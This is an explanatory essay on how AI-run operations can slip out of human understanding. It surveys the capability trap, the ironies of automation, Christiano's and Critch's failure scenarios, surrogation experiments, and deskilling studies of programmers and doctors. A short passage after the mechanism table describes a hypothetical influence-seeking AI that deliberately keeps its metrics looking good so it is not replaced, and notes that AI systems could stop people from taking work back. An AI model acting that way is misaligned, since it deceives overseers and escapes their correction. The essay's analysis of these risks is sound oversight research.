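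Suppose a team spends 32 hours a week on production and 8 on improvement, and makes one unit per hour of production. If it moves all 40 hours to production, weekly output rises from 32 units to 40. If productivity then falls by 3% a week because nobody is maintaining the process, output stays above its old level for eight weeks and drops below it in the ninth. A manager who judges the decision after a month will conclude that it was a success.

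Repenning and Sterman also found that managers who believed workers were lazy put more pressure on them. The workers cut corners in response, which raised output, and the managers wrongly took this as confirmation that the workers had been lazy. Neshenko and Ryall count this as an earlier case of the same problem, since the managers learned only from the results of their own choices.

In an AI-run operation, the equivalent of improvement time is the time people spend reading unusual cases, examining how the agents reached their decisions, and updating the rules. If a company cuts this work to save money, cost per case falls at once and the agents keep performing well for a while. The manager may conclude that the work was unnecessary. Sometimes that will be true, but the manager can't tell from the metric until the process has had time to deteriorate.

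### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The people who supervise automated work also change, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still rely on people for whatever they can't automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

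Monitoring an automated process and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. People are poor at watching for rare faults, and Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. It also requires a current picture of what the process is doing, which people build up as they actively control it. Someone who steps in suddenly has to act before forming that picture. Later experiments have tested how much skill and knowledge people lose when AI does the work.

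Bainbridge saw that the first years of automation can be misleading because the first supervisors used to do the work by hand and still have the skills to do it. Their successors never learn those skills. A company could therefore automate a process, confirm that its supervisors can handle failures, and lose that ability several years later as those supervisors retire or leave, without changing anything about the system.

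An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a valve starts to leak, the controller opens another to keep the pressure steady, and the operator sees normal pressure until the controller can no longer compensate. On a refund desk, agents might keep average refund costs on target by rejecting more borderline claims as fraud increases. The manager would see a stable cost while honest customers were denied refunds to offset the fraud.

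Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators. This investment is hard to justify to a finance director, because the system's good record is the usual argument for spending less on training.

Her argument is weaker where a second automatic system can take over, or where a failure gives people hours to work out what to do. A company can also decide to stop a failed process rather than ever have people take it over. This is reasonable for a refund desk that can close for a day, but not for an operation that has to keep running.

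### Requisite variety

According to the "law of requisite variety", which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, a system needs enough different responses to counteract the different disturbances it faces. In the simplest version, where a given response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If a customer service desk faces 12 kinds of problem and can only refund, replace or refuse, there will be at least four different outcomes, so it can't get the one it wants in every case.

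Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of four things anyone needs to be in control. They distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice. A desk may employ a fraud expert and still fail because its procedures never send cases to that person. Timing also matters, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, however powerful the heating.

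AI agents can shift this balance in either direction. They can give a company new abilities, for instance by letting people who can't program build software. But if the company dismisses employees who could handle unusual problems, it loses responses that the agents may not replace. Chin and colleagues argue that this happened at the payments company Klarna, where an AI assistant handled routine queries quickly but service on unusual ones got worse. AI can also create more disturbances, such as fake evidence that courts have to check. The people in charge can therefore lose control even if no AI system is trying to gain it.

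Adding rules to control agents can make this problem worse. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which aligning an agent more strictly with the company's goals usually leaves it with fewer ways to respond. If a company adds a rule after every mistake, its agents may stop repeating those mistakes but become unable to handle new situations.

Under the law, agents with enough variety of their own can cope with every disturbance even if leaders know very little about the operation. Chin and colleagues also draw on Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates, but that model could be inside the agent. Leaders need understanding to deal with problems the agents can't handle, including problems the agents cause.

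### Optimizing what is easy to measure

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described what might happen if agents became extremely good at doing what their companies ask. Part I of *What failure looks like* argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe.

Christiano distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. When results are quick to measure, people can try many things and keep whatever works, as a company does to learn which advertisement gets the most clicks. Other goals, such as making customers better off in ten years, require people to reason about what is happening and why. Christiano expects machine learning to improve the first method much faster than the second. Institutions would then become very good at reducing reported crime, for example, without becoming equally good at preventing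 crime. People would notice where some measures fell short and choose better ones, but eventually the systems would be too complicated for them to see what was going wrong.

Results would look good for much of this time. Christiano writes that people would really get richer for a while, and that informed people would disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Appearing prosperous would itself be one of the easily measured goals the systems pursued.

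The strongest reason for doubt is that companies run by people already chase easily measured goals, such as sales figures and quarterly profits, and usually correct the worst results. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* reads the argument as claiming that the gap between easily measured goals and others is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, and questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. AI may also make more things measurable, such as whether a customer got a fair answer.

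However, companies will probably use AI first where performance is easy to measure. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that companies will hand decisions to AI where they can verify its performance, whether or not it reasons as people do. They expect this to happen fastest where feedback is frequent, mistakes are limited or reversible, the objective is easy to specify and someone is clearly accountable. They also warn that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. If they are right, companies will gain most of their experience with AI on goals that are easy to measure, and may trust it too much on goals that are harder to measure.

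The economist Robin Hanson raised another objection in 2019. Economists have studied for decades how employers and other "principals" get agents to act in their interests, and Hanson saw nothing in that work suggesting that the problem gets much worse as agents become more intelligent. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the same literature in 2020 and found that it settled little either way, partly because its models seldom cover a principal who is unaware of what the agent could do. A leader who no longer understands the operation is in a similar position.

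It also matters whether people could reverse course once they noticed a problem. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this would become difficult after people had delegated work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. A single company can reverse course more easily because it can usually hire people or buy the service elsewhere, unless its competitors and suppliers have automated the same work and few people still know how to do it.

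### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a "production web" of automated firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). AI tools first help managers and then replace them, because companies that automate can decide faster and outcompete those that don't. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, in ways that people find increasingly hard to follow. Production and profits grow, but the firms eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air. By then, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down.

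Critch mainly argues that no particular company or AI system has to cause this. If one firm refused to automate, another would take its place. Critch called this kind of process "agent-agnostic" because the result depends more on the pressures on firms than on which firms respond to them. An investigator examining one company at a time might find that each had good accounts and an obedient AI system.

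In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected that competition was not enough to explain the outcome. The firms' owners and customers would not want to run out of air, and AI systems that really served them would warn them and help them negotiate limits, so he thought the story needed AI systems that were failing to do what people wanted. Critch replied that aligning each system with its own users does not guarantee that the users will cooperate. Countries and companies run by people have often failed to agree on limits to pollution, despite knowing about the damage.

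The disagreement is partly about how much good advice helps. Honest AI systems would make it easier to detect a shared problem and check that everyone was keeping an agreement, but they would not remove the temptation to leave the sacrifices to others. The story is much more extreme than anything a refund desk could cause, but its early stages are familiar. If a retailer's AI purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' AI sales agents, each company may have excellent figures while nobody at any of them can explain why prices across the industry have risen.

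### Which mechanisms need a misaligned agent

A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its company or users want. Most of these mechanisms work without one.

| Mechanism | Does it need a misaligned agent? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures inside an average | No | Separate results for unusual cases |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | No | Trials of options that the agent ranks lower |
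| Capability trap | No | Records of time spent on reviews and improvement |
| Bainbridge's ironies | No | Unannounced exercises in which people take over |
| Too little variety | No | A list of problems for which there is no adequate response |
| Optimizing what is easy to measure | Not a disobedient one, but its measure must differ from what people want | Checks on outcomes that the agent was not optimizing |
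| Production web | Disputed | Costs that appear in no single firm's accounts |

The scenario in Part II of *What failure looks like* does depend on misaligned agents. Christiano suggests that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system might deliberately keep its metrics good, since people would replace it if results were poor. Checking the metrics more often would not help much if the system controlled the data behind them.

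Whether a failure counts as misalignment depends partly on how one describes it. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A rubber seal failed because it could not cope with the cold, which was a lack of variety. But NASA launched in the cold because it was under pressure to fly often, so one can also say that its goals of launching quickly and launching safely conflicted. The same two descriptions fit an agent that keeps costs on target by rejecting honest claims. It may have no better way to detect fraud, or the company may have given it a target that conflicts with treating customers fairly.

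The distinction still matters when a company decides what to check. The agents on the invented refund desk tried to handle every case properly but failed on 160 of the unusual ones, and tests for deception or disobedience could miss those failures. If the agents are honest, leaders can start looking for such failures more easily, because they can ask which kinds of case are hardest for the agents and which options the agents have never tried.

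## Experiments on managers who take the measure for the goal

A manager can stop noticing an operation's problems just by forgetting what its metrics stand for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this mistake surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. On a refund desk that is supposed to treat customers fairly, a manager who surrogates would see a resolution rate of 80% and believe that the desk had treated 80% of customers fairly.

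### How surrogation differs from gaming

People who game a metric know that they are raising the number without serving the goal. Suppose a supervisor earns a bonus for a high resolution rate and sets the desk's agents to close each conversation after one reply. A supervisor who is gaming the metric knows that some customers leave without help, and would probably drop the rule if the bonus ended. One who is surrogating, or mistaking the metric for the goal, thinks the desk is helping more people and would keep the rule even without the bonus. The dashboard looks the same in both cases, but only the supervisor who is gaming the metric could explain why the rate rose.

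Harris and Tayler (2019), in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, list three conditions for surrogation, taken from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick: the goal is fairly abstract, the measure is concrete and conspicuous, and the person accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* offers some support for the contrast between abstract goals and concrete measures. In this brain-imaging experiment, regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategy. This makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't establish that the difference leads managers to make worse decisions.

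Real cases rarely reveal what people sincerely believed. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships, and it tracked this by counting the products it sold to each customer. Harris and Tayler blame surrogation. But employees who open an account in secret probably know that they aren't building a relationship with that customer, and those under investigation mentioned pressure more often than incentives. Surrogation is a better explanation for the managers, who called sales of products that customers didn't need or want "slippage" and accepted them as a normal part of business.

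### Pay tied to one measure or several

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. They predicted that managers would surrogate most when paid on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when paid on several measures of the same goal. Both predictions held. Participants kept favoring the measure after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when favoring it cost them money, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

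Harris and Tayler argue that using several measures helps because it reminds people that no single number captures the strategy. However, several measures can all miss the same problem, as the refund desk's measures miss fake photographs. Basing a manager's pay on all of them might prevent surrogation without exposing the fraud.

A later experiment illustrates how hard it is to separate surrogation from self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to act as the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but could harm the very old, the very young and the sick. Half received a fixed sum and half 20% of the savings. The average choice on the nine-option scale was 4.56 with fixed pay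 and 6.98 with the bonus, a large difference of about one standard deviation. But the options that counted as more surrogation also paid a bigger bonus, so someone who fully understood the danger and wanted the money would have made the same choice.

Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible. The two groups' average choices were 6.03 and 5.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 80 people, though, the experiment can't rule out a true difference of one and a half options.

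Eliminating bonuses would probably not eliminate surrogation, because according to Harris and Tayler, the presence of a metric is enough to cause some of it.

### Choosing a strategy and only discussing it

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) tested another remedy in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*. Managers who helped select the strategy surrogated less. The researchers were surprised not to find the same benefit when managers deliberated about the strategy without choosing it. They concluded that making the choice appears both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong as a general rule, because the same researchers had already reduced surrogation by tying pay to several measures.

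The hospital group Intermountain Healthcare took a similar approach. Harris and Tayler describe how its doctors helped write a strategy for avoiding unnecessary treatment of lower back pain, most of which goes away within weeks. The group measured whether doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending a scan or something more invasive. It set the target at 80%, because some patients need treatment at once, and paid no bonus for meeting it. Intermountain's managers believe that involving the doctors helped them look past the metric. However, there was no comparison group, and Tayler had advised the company.

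Leaders of AI-run operations may often be like people who discussed a strategy but didn't choose it. An agent might propose a plan and the measures for judging it, and the leader might ask a few questions and approve. The 2013 experiment did not test whether approving someone else's proposal counts as choosing.

### Explaining decisions to a boss

The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley used chess to separate gaming from surrogation in an experiment published in 2019. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes the experiment in detail. Chess has a crude measure of who is winning, the material count, which is based only on the pieces left on the board. A better measure, the engine score, also reflects where those pieces stand.

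Experienced chess players took the role of employees. In each of three phases, they studied ten boards and their material counts, then bet on whether white or black would win. Two of the games had engine scores of 4.34 and 4.36, so the leading side was about equally far ahead in both. The material count was 4 in one game and 0 in the other, where the whole advantage came from position. A good player should bet about the same on each. Bentley therefore measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a positional one.

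The players first bet for themselves. They then bet on behalf of a boss, who divided a bonus among four employees after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards or the results. Finally they bet for themselves again. Every player wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only one group knew that the boss would read them.

Players whose explanations stayed private became more biased towards material when they worked for the boss, which is gaming. They remained biased after the boss had gone, when the bias could only cost them money. Bentley interpreted this lasting bias as surrogation. Players who knew that the boss would read their explanations bet much as they had in the first phase, both while they worked for the boss and afterwards.

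Both groups wrote explanations, so the act of writing can't explain the difference. Players whose reasons reached the boss had less need to make their bets match the material count. Bentley found a larger effect among people who strongly prefer to be consistent. This suggests that gaming can turn into surrogation, as people who act on a measure for long enough adjust their beliefs to fit their actions. Habit is another possible explanation, because players could keep betting the same way for a while without changing their beliefs.

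### When surrogation does little harm

The damage from taking a measure for the goal depends on how closely the two match. In an example from Harris and Tayler, a production manager who has to make good ball bearings can safely treat "10 millimeters in diameter, plus or minus 0.0001" as the goal. But a manager judged by the number of returns might persuade customers to record returned parts as rework.

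Some executives may want their staff to surrogate, or treat the measure as the goal. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020), in *Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance*, surveyed 323 middle and upper managers who had used corporate dashboards. The managers believed that dashboards with measures tailored to their work improved their own performance and the company's. The researchers suggest that intentional surrogation may be useful at lower levels, where a supervisor can serve the strategy by hitting a well-chosen number. In an earlier article, they warned that dashboards on phones and tablets encourage companies to show only a few measures, which could make surrogation worse.

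A survey like this is a poor test of whether surrogation does harm, because managers who have confused the measure with the goal will judge their performance by the measure and report that things are going well. The argument for intentional surrogation also assumes that someone higher up still checks whether the measure fits the goal. When AI agents take over the lower levels, most of the remaining people are those who must make that check.

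### A trial of AI advice with 976 managers

People can also become surer of a plan that hasn't improved. *Beyond Black Boxes*, an article in *Strategy Science*, reports a randomized trial from December 2024 that compared how managers and independent experts judged the managers' plans. A manager's confidence is another measure that a company might mistake for the quality of its decisions, though the trial did not test surrogation directly.

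The researchers recruited the managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After watching a three-minute video on how to set out a strategy as a chain of causes and effects, each manager wrote at least 250 words on building a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. The managers estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in their reasoning from 1 to 7. They then revised the plan and gave both figures again.

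For the revision, the researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups. One group worked alone. Another could consult GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in a chat window. The third had the same window but used Aristotle, a system built to make the reasoning behind a strategy explicit. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, with one agent directing each request either to an agent that proposed causal theories or to one that explained and coached. Two experts scored all 1,952 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had produced them.

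The table gives the effect of each tool compared with working alone. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change after revision | GPT-4o, all managers | Aristotle, all managers | Aristotle, managers with 10 or more years' experience | Aristotle, managers with PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3* | +4.0 | +8.4* |
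| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21* | +0.23* | +0.39* | −0.06 |
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26* | −0.03 | +0.42* | +0.16 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success (percentage points) | +6.2* | −0.9 | +5.2 | +5.0 |

GPT-4o improved the plans on average and Aristotle did not, but the two tools raised managers' confidence by almost the same amount. A company choosing between them by users' confidence would have had no reason to prefer GPT-4o.

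*Beyond Black Boxes* concludes that AI amplifies overconfidence. The results for Aristotle fit that conclusion better than those for GPT-4o, whose users raised their estimates by less than the experts did. The tools' effects on belief were also modest. Managers who worked alone raised their estimates by about 5 points just by revising their plans, more than either tool added on average.

Aristotle seems to have helped managers with at least ten years in management. The paper describes them as improving without inflated confidence, but their confidence rose more than the average for Aristotle's users. Some of that increase may have been justified, since their plans got better. The apparent benefit needs to be tested again, because only 184 managers had that much experience and they were spread over three groups. Three of the 16 comparisons for these managers were significant, and chance alone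 would produce about one.

The 113 managers with PhDs raised their own estimates the most, but without a significant improvement in quality. Of those who used Aristotle, 64% asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas. This pattern suggests that questioning an AI system is more useful than handing it the task. But the managers chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the results.

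A better plan also doesn't prove that the manager understands it, because GPT-4o may have supplied the improvement. The researchers did not take the AI away and ask managers to defend their plans or predict what would happen if an assumption failed. Comprehension tests of programmers come closer to measuring this kind of understanding.

### From short tasks to executives' jobs

Executives differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make surrogation more or less common. The managers in the 976-person trial had four years of managerial experience on average, and those who consulted the AI asked it roughly two questions each. Akinyele's participants could earn at most $9 on top of their $2.50 fee. An executive's bonus might be thousands of times larger, which is a stronger reason both to favor the measure and to find out if it is wrong.

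Years of experience may protect managers less than one would hope. Bentley's chess players knew the game well enough to know that position matters, but working briefly for a boss still biased their later bets. But executives can visit the warehouse, call a customer or ask a colleague, and they live with their decisions long enough to see some of the consequences. These experiments were too short to show whether people eventually correct themselves.

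Trottier and Gordon (2016) provide some evidence on whether substitutes for managers give misleading results. They repeated a financial reporting experiment with students that other researchers had run with senior managers. The students' answers differed significantly from the managers', but both sets of answers supported the same conclusion. If surrogation experiments are similar, the direction of an effect may carry over to executives even though its size doesn't. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2012 or 2013 experiments, so it is hard to know how reliable even the direction is.

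The 976-person trial has other limits. The researchers used an easy problem and only three of Aristotle's ten agents, reasoning that any effect under those conditions would be worth pursuing. The full system might do better on a harder problem. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Better advice could make managers' confidence more justified or give them less reason to check.

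### Diagnostic and interactive use in the laboratory

Paying people to hit a target on one measure is a strong form of diagnostic control. The experiments suggest that it can change what people believe about the things a company measures, as well as draw their attention away from the things it doesn't. But none of the experiments directly compared the two styles of control by randomly assigning some managers to watch a metric for deviations and others to question it regularly.

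These experiments test some of the ingredients of interactive control. The boss in Bentley's experiment read the reasons behind the bets, which is part of what happened in the meetings Simons described, but could not question the players or challenge their reasoning. The 2013 result is less encouraging, because debate is central to interactive control and deliberation alone did not help. However, that deliberation was about which strategy to adopt, while Simons's managers repeatedly debated new data and changed their plans as a result. A weekly review in which nobody can change anything may be closer to the 2013 experiment than to Simons's meetings.

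In Bentley's experiment, the players whose judgment stayed sound were those who knew the boss would read their explanations. If an AI agent both makes a decision and explains it, no employee gets that protection. The leader might still learn something from reading the explanation, but Bentley's test of surrogation looked at the players' bets, not at whether the boss understood the games better.

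## Tests of what people still know after AI has done their work

Researchers test how well people understand work that AI has done for them by taking the AI away, or by planting a fault in the finished work and asking people to find it. Several groups have tested programmers in these ways since late 2025, and others have studied doctors who examined patients without their usual AI. The programmers mostly produced more with AI. Some studies found that they understood the result less well, while others found no overall loss of understanding.

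### Why researchers take the AI away

Finished work reflects what a person and an AI system can do together. In an experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half the students used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves.

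All the students had first taken a quiz on web programming. Students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games in the chatbot group, but scores made little difference in the agent group because nearly all of its games worked well. A teacher who saw only the games could have identified the stronger programmers in the chatbot group but not in the agent group.

Research that measures only output also can't show whether people still understand the work. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, gave 24 developers either an assistant or an agent version of the coding tool GitHub Copilot. Average time on a task was 61.7% lower with the agent, but correctness did not improve significantly. Developers with the agent also shifted towards passive supervision. This may have reduced their understanding, which time and correctness don't measure.

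Researchers can take the AI away to see whether people can carry on alone, or plant faults in work that looks finished to see whether people can find them. The second test is closer to a supervisor's job. It also lets researchers calculate the share of faults a reviewer finds, because they know how many they planted. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted faults has found 80%, whereas one who reports eight errors in an ordinary month may have found all of them or a quarter of them. The 80% is still a rough measure, because someone whose true rate was anywhere between about 58% and 92% could plausibly get the same result.

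Routine metrics on an AI-run operation don't measure how well people would perform without the agents, because the agents stay switched on. They also can't measure what share of the faults people find, since nobody knows how many there are.

### Finding faults in code that had passed its tests

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understood code they had written by hand, code they had produced with AI, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each received three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices.

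Every participant solved one task by hand, solved another with an AI chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and told participants the condition only after they had read the description. They said the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would memorize the code for a test. They checked each solution against a set of tests and sent it back for revision if it failed.

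The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The programs still compiled but gave wrong results because, for example, a number was off by one or a plus had become a minus. Participants had to find the faults by reading, without running the code or asking an AI.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
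|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of reported faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants finished the search about 20% faster in their own code than in the code they had produced with AI. That difference was only 30 seconds, while AI had cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. But participants missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In a program that calculates invoices, one missed fault could easily take up more than the ten minutes saved.

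The difference in how quickly people find faults in handwritten and AI-assisted code may be small. Oertel and colleagues measured the time participants needed per fault found, which reflects both speed and accuracy, and adjusted it for differences in task, order and experience. Participants needed 22% less time per fault in code they had written by hand than in AI-assisted code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%. They were much slower in unseen code, at 87 seconds per fault, compared with 42 in AI-assisted code and 33 in handwritten code.

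Memory accounts for some of the advantage. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs and 34% of those in the AI-assisted ones. The gap might be narrower after six months, because people also forget code they wrote by hand. But it might persist if people can more easily reconstruct a solution they once worked out themselves.

The AI model was a version of Qwen3-32B small enough for the researchers to run themselves, with its reasoning mode turned off. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed all ten times. Participants therefore had to correct it, and probably learned something by doing so. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could give people less reason to study the code, but could also write code closer to what they expect, which would be easier to follow.

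### Explaining, predicting and correcting

The other experiments tested different abilities, which may be one reason their results disagree. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied what people learn about a new tool. Its participants were 52 mostly junior software developers who knew Python but not Trio, a set of ready-made Python functions for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

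Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The scores differed most on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, suggests that the group without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Five of the participants who searched for planted faults similarly said that their own earlier mistakes had taught them where to look.

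Balepur and colleagues asked their students questions that come close to two of the three tests of understanding, explanation and prediction. Students who had used the chatbot correctly explained the purpose of a piece of their own code 86% of the time, compared with 63% for students who had used the agent. The two groups scored about the same, 75% and 74%, when asked to predict what a particular change to the code would do. The researchers suggest that these scores may be similar because the prediction questions were too easy, or because people who work with an agent still learn how the program behaves. The second possibility would be good news for leaders, who usually need to predict an operation's behavior more than they need to recognize its code. But the evidence is weak because each student answered at most three prediction questions.

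The agent's users were much worse than the chatbot's users at recognizing their own code. Shown two pieces of code that did the same thing, they picked the one from their program 59% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The chatbot's users picked correctly 96% of the time.

The students then added features to their games without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. A statistical breakdown of the scores suggests that two effects canceled out. Students who had used the agent began with better games, which raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, but they understood the code less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. These figures are uncertain because the breakdown relies on correlations. Still, taking the AI away has a weakness as a test, because people may cope for a while by building on the good work it left them. A company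 that switched off its agents for a day might wrongly conclude that its staff understood the system.

Two smaller studies found no overall loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports application of about 3,800 lines. With Copilot, the students took half as long on the first part of the work and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so the students knew the application better by the time they used Copilot, which may have hidden a loss. A study of 15 people would also probably detect only a large effect.

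In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to a shopping website with 247 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT. Average comprehension on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.59 in that group and 0.62 in the other. Everyone then had to add a login feature without AI or the web, and only three succeeded, one from the ChatGPT group and two from the other. This task was too hard to show much about the effect of AI, because most of the students would have failed it anyway.

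The studies that found a clear loss tested participants on things they would otherwise have worked out themselves, either their own code or a tool they had to learn. Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about an existing application that none of the students had written. This suggests that AI reduces what people learn by doing the work more than what they learn by exploring existing software, but this is only a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

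### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

People who used the same AI assistant learned very different amounts from it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the Trio trial and identified six ways participants used AI.

| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
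| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then gradually handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 developers in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as those without AI, and they were no slower. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The developers who generated code and then asked about it worked almost the same way as those who handed over the whole task, except that they spent a few extra minutes asking questions.

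The other programming studies found similar patterns. In the fault-finding experiment, participants tended to find faults more slowly if more of their final code came from the model, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Qiao and colleagues split their students into two halves by how well they understood the application. With Copilot, the half that understood it better switched from writing code to reviewing it about 11 times on average, compared with about twice for the other half. In the game experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on questions about their code, while those who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. Even the first group scored lower than the chatbot users, who averaged about 84%.

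These comparisons don't prove that asking questions or reviewing edits produces understanding. People chose how to use the AI, and curious or skilled people may both ask more questions and learn more. The careful reviewers in the game experiment had done better on the quiz at the start. The most successful group in the Trio trial had two people.

Alakmeh and colleagues classified eight of their 21 students as "AI-steered", meaning that they needed AI to understand the task or plan the work. Four of the five who had ChatGPT finished the first task, but none of the eight finished any task without AI. Their average comprehension score was 0.36, about half that of the other students. But the researchers used comprehension scores and task results to form the groups, so some of the difference comes from how the groups were defined. Three of the eight never had AI during the study, so using ChatGPT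 in the experiment can't explain their poor results. Weak programmers may be more likely to depend on AI, or years of depending on it may have kept these students from building their skills. A trial could help separate these explanations by giving everyone the same assistant and randomly choosing who has to ask for explanations.

### Doctors examining patients without AI

Some of the few measurements of experienced professionals doing their real jobs come from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors judge their performance partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

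Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. If skill loss caused the fall, the kind of fading Bainbridge warned about can happen within three months.

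A center's ordinary statistics could easily hide a decline like this. Suppose that after AI was introduced, doctors used it in half of their examinations and detected adenomas in 34% of those and 22.4% of the rest. The overall rate would be 28.2%, almost exactly what it was before.

The study did not assign examinations to AI at random, so the two sets of patients may have differed. If doctors turned on the AI for patients they considered high-risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The review also mentions seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. A heavier workload could also have lowered the rate by leaving doctors less time to look. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

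A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, which is easier to record than adenoma detection because it does not require a laboratory. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

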